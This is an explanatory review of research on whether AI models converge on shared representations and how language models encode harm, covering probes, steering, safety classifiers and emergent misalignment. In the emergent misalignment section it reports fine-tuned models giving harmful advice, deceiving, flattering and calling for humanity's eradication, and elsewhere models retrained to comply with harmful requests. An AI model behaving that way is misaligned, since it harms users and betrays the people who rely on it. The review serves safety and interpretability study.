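One problem affects global measures, which take the similarities between all pairs of items into account. The most common is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. It is 1 if two models have the same pattern of similarities, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Suppose that two representations consist of unrelated random numbers with a variance of 1, with dx numbers per item in the first and dy in the second. Any number in the first will vary together with any number in the second very slightly, by accident, and the square of this accidental covariance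 averages 1/(n − 1). There are dx·dy such pairs of numbers, so the total, which Gröger and colleagues call interaction energy, averages

dx·dy / (n − 1).

With 1,024 items and representations of 768 and 4,096 numbers, that is about 3,075, although the two have no real connection at all.

CKA divides this total by a measure of how strongly each representation varies with itself, which keeps the score below 1 but doesn't remove the accidental part. For two noise representations of d numbers each, CKA is about d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 items, that is 0.2 if d is 256, 0.5 if d is 1,024, and 0.8 if d is 4,096. Real representations vary in fewer independent ways than noise does, so their baselines are lower, but a wider model can still look more similar to other models just because it is wider.

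The search for the best layer causes a second problem. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match. Researchers therefore usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With M pairs of layers, chance alone can raise the highest score above the average by an amount that grows no faster than √(log M). Suppose chance scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 pairs, and the highest score will exceed the mean by at most 0.017 on average. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, which raises the limit to 0.044. In simulations with these numbers of layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the deeper pair did score higher, even though both pairs contained only noise. In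 a real network, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller.

Neighbour overlap does much better on the first problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one model has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among its ten neighbours in the other. The chance score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01, whatever the models' widths, and a score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that.

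### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that pictures and captions no longer correspond. They recompute the score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold is a score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

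or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14 and hardly changes.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models grew more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which items were near each other, but not in the distances between those items.

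Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the original. It is weaker because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round.

### Was the correction too strong?

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in scale and in the information they use. Overlap depends only on which items go together, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences. Their global measure uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. Connecting 1,024 items takes 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models share. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared more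 links than expected by chance, and the score generally rose with capability.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

The lengths are relative to a typical large distance in each model, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10 percent longer in one model has a weight of 0.91 if τ is 1, 0.39 if τ is 0.1, and almost zero if τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the average tree score fell to 83, 35 and 5.5 percent of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell by similar amounts. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the scores also rose less steeply with capability, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things belong together, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

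A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) raised problems for both papers. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two models shared, so tree overlap mostly reflects shared nearest neighbours. The other links still matched more often than chance, but showed no clear trend with model size. This weakens You and colleagues' case for global convergence.

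In contrast, they object that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can understate similarity. The CKA score expected by chance is higher in layers whose representations vary in more independent ways. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from those layers, so those layers set the threshold even if the best real match is in another layer. For example, if a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.55 and 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25. The larger model then seems less similar to the vision model, despite its higher raw score.

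Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any family. The correction may therefore have removed some real global convergence, and they regard the question as open. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend in either direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a newer case for global agreement, that language and vision models match approximately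 up to a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged.

They also found that the correlation with model size can change sign depending on how the representations are prepared. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, it was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with Huh and colleagues' method, but −1.00 and −0.92 with a simpler standard way of scaling. It is well established that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would predict, but whether they share more as they grow seems to depend partly on technical choices that have nothing to do with the world.

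### Larger collections and better captions

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If only one other picture shows a boat, almost any competent model will match it to a picture of a harbour. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between the neighbours chosen by a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap of at least 0.35 on the larger collections. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might reasonably choose one photographed in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably choose the caption of a different car of the same make.

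The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Shi and colleagues confirmed this on another set of pictures. They argue that the ten-item score falls at least partly because the test becomes finer, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion that vision and language models agree on broad categories, such as cars and boats, but arrange the members of each category differently.

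Most of these comparisons use language models from 2022 and 2023. When Koepke and colleagues tested newer ones on the Wikipedia captions, models with better scores in reasoning and general knowledge no longer matched the vision models more closely. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues say they think the captions were partly responsible. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

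Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, a vision model and a language model can reach an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Overlap did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics. This makes sense if the models share knowledge about ordinary things, since that is what photographs and captions are about. But it means a model could become much more capable in other ways without becoming more similar to the rest.

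### Models that predict the results of actions

Half of what a world model does is predict what happens when someone acts, which a vision model or a language model need not do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (August 2026) tested systems that make such predictions. Each system had a ready-made vision network, which the researchers left unchanged, and a second network that learned to predict the next image's representation from earlier images and actions. The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope.

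The researchers varied the vision network and compared the neighbours inside the second network, the predictor. With three types of vision network based on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the predictors became more alike during the first ten rounds of training in most tasks. The overlap usually dropped at the start of training, when the predictor scrambled what it received, and then rose again, so the predictors were not just copying a similarity between the vision networks. With ResNet, an older vision network design, the predictor remained different.

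To test whether the similarity was useful, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small connecting pieces between them. In the maze, the combined systems succeeded in 72 to 90 percent of attempts. In a task that involved getting past a wall, success ranged from zero to 64 percent, depending on which predictors they combined and in which order.

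These results suggest that learning to predict the same environment can make models more alike, which is the kind of convergence the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on. But the similarity didn't rise steadily with longer training. The ResNet system also did worst at four of the five tasks, so its failure to converge might be due to its design or its lower capability. Because all the predictors had the same architecture and learned from the same simulations, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the similarity came from the environment itself.

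### Shared data or a shared world?

The main alternative explanation is that models are similar because people made their training data. Photographers choose what to photograph, writers choose what to mention, and many models learn from the same parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make systems that think like humans, and that everyone builds on similar hardware. Models could then converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

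Training methods also affect how similarly models represent the world. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters whose representations match those of vision models more closely than the representations of language models 660 times its size do. The model learns to predict one representation from another, rather than the next word. Size is therefore a poor guide to similarity when training methods differ. This doesn't refute the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world, because some methods may recover the world's structure more efficiently than others.

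Some other evidence fits both explanations equally well. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that language models and other text models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the error in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of its frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the error. More examples of "dog" might give a model a more accurate picture of dogs, or just of how people talk about them.

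Shared data probably doesn't fully explain why models represent the world alike. A photograph of a harbour and a sentence about it have no pixels or letters in common. If a model trained only on pictures matches one trained only on text, the match must come from something outside both, and the harbour itself is an obvious candidate. Huh and colleagues found that a model that learns which colours occur together in photographs arranges them in much the same way as a language model that has only read about them, and that both arrangements resemble human perception. People may still have influenced this result, because cameras record colour in three channels that suit human eyes.

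Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the evidence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This seems the safer reading for now. Supporting a stronger claim would require comparing models trained on data that people had neither selected nor described. People's influence on the data may not matter much for harbours and dogs, because people's photographs and sentences about them mostly depend on what harbours and dogs are like. People's opinions probably shape the record of harm far more. If two models each learned from the verdicts of a different judge in the toy village, they would agree about harm just because both judges followed the same rule.

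### What matching neighbours would mean for harm

Neighbour overlap is averaged over a whole collection, so it can reveal very little about how similarly two models represent a single concept. If ten of the 1,024 items concerned harm and two models had no neighbours in common for any of them, an overall score of 0.16 would fall only to 0.158.

A model can also represent a concept without the concept having much effect on which items are neighbours. If a model's representations consist of 100 independent features of equal strength, one of which is harm, an item's neighbours depend almost entirely on the other 99. Two models could both have a clear harm direction and still share few neighbours, because their other features differ. They could also share nearly all their neighbours when only one of them represents harm. For example, a stabbing and an operation might be neighbours in both models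 because each involves a blade, a body and blood, even if only one model distinguishes them by whether the person ends up worse off.

A strong match would still be informative if the collection were large and consisted mainly of harmful and harmless events. Someone could label some of the events, classify each new one by the labels of its nearest neighbours, and get mostly the same answers from both models. That would make it much easier to explain to one system what another has learned. Both models could still be wrong, though, and existing results give little reason to expect such a match in the difficult cases. Vision and language models share broad categories, but disputes about harm concern fine distinctions within them, such as whether an insult to a family is more like an injury or a rude remark. Many of the disputed cases also can't be photographed, such as a betrayal that the victim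 never discovers.

Bangachev and colleagues explain why neighbours match by treating a representation as approximately a sum of attributes, such as "has four legs" or "can fly" for an animal. In their account, different models represent an object as having the same attributes but give them different weights, so objects with many attributes in common are neighbours in every model, while the exact distances vary. Applied to harm, this means two models would both represent an assault as involving injury, fear and a loss of income. If one gave more weight to injury and the other to fear, they could rank a threat and a painless wound in opposite orders. They would share the parts of harm but not a single scale of it, as in the village where a good model kept injury and dishonour separate. Agreement should also be weakest for unusual cases, because models are trained on so few examples of them.

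Even if two models' representations matched perfectly, we wouldn't know what they represented. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, something besides the correlation must explain why the state represents dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". A direction inside a language model might likewise respond to damage to people, to descriptions that sound violent, or to whatever readers would condemn. These usually occur together in ordinary text, so two models could respond only to condemnation, match each other on every example, and both miss a harm that nobody had thought to condemn.

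## Do language models represent harm as one thing or many?

Researchers can often find a direction in a chatbot's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. But developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so the direction could encode whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. We need to know that models represent harm at all before asking whether they represent it as one thing or many.

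### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where a chatbot mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and forms a representation at each one. At the last token of the user's request, the representations of harmful requests that the model answered were close to those of harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the whole input, after markers that the chat software adds, the representations of the harmful requests it answered were instead close to those of harmless requests it answered. So the model seems to represent whether a request is harmful and, a few tokens later, whether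 it will refuse.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the same difference for refused and accepted requests. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

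One experiment tested whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's representations while it runs. The model was told that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and allowed to answer only "Certainly" or "No". It normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

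The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make refusal-like words more likely. If so, steering along it would produce "No" whether or not the model represented the cake as harmful. It also produces "No" when the user wants to make a bomb. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing because steering along it makes models refuse ordinary requests, yet here it produced "Certainly", the right answer if the request is harmful.

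Zhao and colleagues also retrained models to accept harmful requests. The models complied, but their representations still marked the requests as harmful. The researchers report that in one test on Qwen2, a classifier using this internal signal recognized 75 percent of disguised harmful requests, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. A chatbot may represent the harm in building a bomb differently from the harm in forging a cheque, even if it represents refusing the two requests in much the same way.

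### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) measured how much such directions differ. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Each probe's weights give a direction. If the model represents harm as one thing, the 55 directions should nearly coincide.

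The researchers compared them using singular value decomposition. This technique finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the probes' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The amount that direction k accounts for is σₖ², and the total is called the energy. The *effective rank* K is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share τ of the energy:

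K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ }

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction held at least 95 percent of the energy of the 55 probes (K = 1 at τ = 0.95). If the probes were equally long and all perpendicular, one direction could hold only 1/55 of the energy, or less than 2 percent. For one direction to hold 95 percent, the average cosine between two probes must be about 0.95. By this measure, the probes for employment scams and racial hate pointed in almost the same direction.

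However, each probe was trained on only ten prompts about its own kind of harm and ten ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. With so few examples, a probe can tell the two sets apart by any difference between them, including their wording, and that difference may be much the same for all 55 kinds of harm.

The probes were right about 90 percent of the time on held-out data from the same sources. Shah and colleagues then tested them together on 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school maths problems, counting a prompt as harmful if any probe flagged it. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was higher in the middle layers, but what the probes had learned didn't fully carry over to new harmful requests.

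Another of their experiments counts against the idea that harm takes up a single dimension. They removed each probe's direction from the representations, replacing each representation x with

x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) w,

which leaves no information along w. Then they trained new probes on what remained. If the model had encoded each kind of harm along a single direction, the new probes should have done no better than chance, but they were right about 87 percent of the time. They also mostly agreed with one another, since one direction held at least 84 percent of their energy in every layer.

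The effective rank therefore measures how similar the probes are, not how many dimensions carry information about harm. A model could encode the distinction between harmful and harmless requests along several perpendicular directions, and all 55 probes could converge on the same one because it was the easiest to find. Removing all 55 directions from the model raised the share of safe answers on one test from 89 to 91 percent, and so did removing only the dominant direction. We would expect this match if the 55 directions were nearly the same. But both effects were small, which suggests that much of the relevant information lay elsewhere.

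The small differences between the probes also had no obvious meaning. Shah and colleagues sorted the 55 probes into clusters, but these matched 11 broader categories no better than chance. One would expect the probes for phishing and identity theft, both types of fraud, to be closer to each other than to the probe for ransomware. With only ten prompts for each kind of harm, the differences may have been mostly noise. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the dominant direction accounted for a smaller share of the energy. Steering with the dominant direction cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94 to 50 percent in Llama but left it at 100 percent in Qwen.

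Llorente-Saguer (2026) later used more examples in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitting directions to 100 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests. These directions separated the two classes in all 12 models tested. The 12 included base models, so models can distinguish such requests before safety training, although by then they have been trained on a great deal of human opinion about harm.

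Even a single kind of harm may not have a direction of its own. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares four models and concludes that one, Gemma, spreads its self-harm signal over many dimensions. A probe could easily separate self-harm prompts from others in Gemma, but the direction between the two classes' averages separated them poorly.

This may be true of Gemma, but the evidence has another explanation. Suppose two features each differ by 1 unit on average between the classes, but within a class one typically varies by 10 units and the other by only 0.1. The difference between averages weights both features equally, so variation in the noisy one hides the difference in the precise one. A probe would mostly ignore the noisy feature and separate the classes almost perfectly, even though nearly all the useful information is in one dimension.

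### What remains after subtracting general harm

Even if all kinds of harm share a direction, the smaller differences between them could still matter. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories of harm. They closely matched the two prompts in each pair in topic and form. One pair, for example, is about how to set up a large hidden indoor farm, with illegal cannabis as the crop in one prompt and heirloom tomatoes in the other.

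For each category c, they calculated v_c, the average difference between the representations of the harmful and harmless prompts. They calculated a general harm vector in the same way, from 100 pairs that covered all the categories, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u. Then they subtracted the part of each category vector that lay along u:

remainder = v_c − (v_c · u) u

For example, if u is (1, 0) and v_c is (0.9, 0.4), the remainder is (0, 0.4). If harm were a single direction, the remainders should encode only a request's topic, such as sex or money, and not whether the request is harmful.

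Park and colleagues steered the models along each remainder while asking them whether harmless requests could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen, the hate remainder added 60.6 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that the model classified as harmful. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five had little or no effect.

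The researchers also counted how often steering made a model refuse a harmless request. The table shows how similar the rankings of the 11 categories by these two effects were for each pair of models.

| Models | Rank correlation for judging requests harmful | Rank correlation for refusing them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

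These results support both a shared core and stable parts. Steering perpendicular to the general harm direction can make a cake recipe seem harmful, which shouldn't happen if harm were only one direction. The parts also seem fairly stable, because largely the same kinds of harm have their own signal in models from three companies. But the parts aren't independent of the core. When Park and colleagues added a remainder at one layer, the representation usually moved towards the general harm direction in later layers, more than it did with random perpendicular directions. A model might first represent hate speech as a distinct kind of harm, then combine that with other signals into a general judgement.

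The results for refusals varied more between models, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is separate from judging harm. In Qwen, the hate remainder had a very large effect on the model's judgement but caused it to refuse only 1 percent of harmless requests. The illegal activity remainder raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time.

Steering shows what a remainder can do when amplified, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Park and colleagues scaled all the remainders in a model to the same length, which gave normally tiny ones as much influence as large ones. They also needed more than twice the strength in Qwen to see much effect. Since they estimated the general harm vector from only 100 pairs, some general harm may have survived the subtraction, but the five remainders that did almost nothing suggest that this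 can't explain all the steering effects. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may contain some refusal as well as harm. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report on one open model, also describes different kinds of harm as sharing a component while remaining distinct. It tracks a direction for each of seven kinds of harm through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from before training to the finished chat model, and the directions never merged. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related harm formed a fairly tight group. Privacy violations stayed furthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

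Some of this pattern was already there before any training, so it must partly come from the wording of the prompts. The largest single change came when the developers first trained the base model to follow instructions. Privacy and hate speech then moved somewhat closer to general harm. This suggests that some of the unity in chat models comes from assistant training rather than from learning to predict text.

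### Parameters shared by different harms

A model can also group harms together in the parameters it uses to produce harmful text. To find these parameters, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, took harmful answers and calculated how much each parameter contributed to them. If L is the model's error in predicting an answer, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce it, then setting a parameter W to zero changes L by roughly

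−W × ∂L/∂W.

A large positive change means the answer becomes much less likely without W. The researchers deleted the parameters with the largest effects, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

Deleting about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters (about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful output, even under test conditions in which the original models readily produced it. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

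Deleting the parameters found from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, deleting those that supported writing malicious software reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues first removed examples that fit both harms being compared, such as requests for software that steals personal data when testing the effect on privacy violations. The parameter sets for different harms shared many parameters with each other, but almost none with a set for answering trivia questions.

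This is good evidence that models use some of the same parameters to produce different kinds of harmful text, but those parameters aren't the model's concept of harm. After the deletion, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers. They also recovered most of the lost ability after *fine-tuning* (further training) on a small set of harmful examples, so the knowledge must have largely survived. The models relied on largely different sets of parameters to produce harmful text, refuse to produce it, detect harm and explain it.

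Harmful output was most clearly separated from ordinary abilities in models trained for safety. Orgad and colleagues compared successive versions of Olmo 3 and found that deletion mostly worked by making the model refuse until the developers trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. After that stage, deletion also damaged its ability to produce harmful answers. The effect of safety training is hard to distinguish from that of more training in general, but Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, did not show this deeper separation.

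Much of the separation of harmful output seems to come from developers discouraging malware, hate speech and pornography alike, which weakens the case that the grouping is natural. If base models had kept harmful output just as separate, we might suspect that something in the world, or at least in human writing, favoured putting the three together. The two judges in the toy village similarly grouped injury with dishonour by applying one rule to both.

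### When bad training spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even called for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports.

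Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also affect what it tells people about their lives, possibly because the model already has a general representation of bad conduct, which the fine-tuning strengthens. The effect would be hard to explain if the model learned each kind of misconduct separately. Bad conduct is broader than harm, because a model that lies or flatters is misbehaving even if nobody ends up worse off. But such a representation would still suggest that models group very different wrongs together, much as people do.

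In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported finding such a direction. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different datasets, and most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement doesn't extend to all kinds of bad training. They extracted directions from Olmo and Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters, using datasets of computer code as well as datasets of advice or conversation.

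| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

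In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were therefore almost as unrelated as two random ones. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which initially gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the direction for bad medical advice reduced this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction for insecure code increased it to 15.3 percent.

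In the unpopular-tastes dataset, the model expresses preferences that are odd but hardly harmful, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction from this dataset matched the direction from bad medical advice more closely than the direction from the same advice written as code did. Harm in particular therefore can't be what these directions have in common. They may represent something like giving conversational answers that most people would reject.

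Li and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that misconduct spreads most to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They measured how far each test prompt was from that data in the original model's representations and compared this distance with how evil the fine-tuned model's response was. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, so responses tended to be worse when the prompt was closer to the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also use a model's representations before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on a prompt afterwards.

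The similarity that determines where misconduct spreads often has little to do with the kind of harm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misconduct spreads more readily across subjects than across tasks. A model that learns to be a bad tutor in one subject tends to be a bad tutor in others, but asking it for a critique instead sharply reduces the effect, even on a similar subject. If the model generalized mainly from a concept of harm, the change from tutoring to reviewing should matter less.

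### Do fine-tuned models share a circuit?

Different directions could still come from the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They fine-tuned one version on bad medical advice, one on reckless financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They focused on attention heads, small parts of a network that carry information from one token to another.

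For each version, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its representation towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads, and three ranked in the top five in all three versions. If the three rankings had been unrelated, the chance of even one such match would have been about one in a thousand.

In October 2026 they reported replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 percent in the medical version, from 51 to 13 percent in the financial version and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports version. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers left the rates at 34, 55 and 43 percent. They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On average, the swapped outputs had between 59 and 119 percent of the original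 heads' effect on whether the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one.

So these three models seem to share part of the mechanism behind their misconduct. But they all started as the same network, in which each head already had its own role, and fine-tuning may just have reused the heads that were easiest to adapt. The final tests also used only nine prompts, and the answers for the preference tests came from the medical version. More importantly, all three datasets consisted of advice, so the study doesn't address Li and colleagues' objection. Repeating it with a model trained on insecure code would be a much better test for a common mechanism.

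Fine-tuned models can have nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but differ greatly in which behaviours have become more common. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. They compared each model with its original version and excluded test prompts that were too close to the training data. If fine-tuning only strengthened a single tendency towards misconduct, models with the same overall rate should usually show a similar mix of behaviours.

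Emergent misalignment may be weak evidence about a model's concept of harm. In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning may mainly change refusal signals shared across many subjects, while representations of harm are more specific to each kind of harm. They haven't tested this, but Orgad and colleagues found a related separation. Deleting certain parameters before fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice reduced emergent misalignment, and this usually worked even when they had identified the parameters using another kind. Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers did not have this effect. Helping someone write malware and volunteering dangerous medical advice therefore seem to depend on different parameters, although most people would call both harmful.

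## Do these measurements detect harm, or wording and company policy?

A harmfulness direction can reflect any consistent difference between the harmful and harmless prompts used to find it, including trivial ones such as punctuation or length. Many studies take harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of dangerous instructions, and everyday ones from the Alpaca dataset. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompt does. A classifier using only the final punctuation could separate the two almost perfectly, so he removed the punctuation before measuring anything. In one test in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe on the model Mistral scored only 2.5 percentage points higher than a classifier based on prompt length alone.

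A probe that doesn't rely on wording could still detect company policy instead of harm. Researchers often take their lists of harms from AI companies' rules, and a model may have learned what those companies forbid rather than what hurts people.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Studies usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one:

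AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher) / (all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfectly separating harmful from harmless prompts gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A classifier with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94, and found that it caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts when set to flag 1 percent of harmless ones.

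AUROC also depends on the choice of harmless prompts, or *negatives*. A request for a banana bread recipe is an easy negative, because it looks nothing like a request for bomb-making instructions. A *hard negative* is a harmless request worded like a harmful one, such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested how much this matters in five chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Following Llorente-Saguer's method, he fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. On new prompts from broad collections, its AUROC was at least 0.996 in every model. On 70 matched pairs, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for help with something harmful, such as spreading malware, and the other with legitimate work, such as analysing it.

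The direction still ranked most pairs correctly, scoring the harmful request above its partner in 58 of the 70 pairs in Llama. But a threshold chosen on AdvBench prompts flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. This can happen when topic affects the score more than harm does. Suppose that spreading malware scores 10 and analysing it scores 9, while starting a cruel rumour scores 5 and reporting one scores 4. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but no threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and the AUROC is 0.75.

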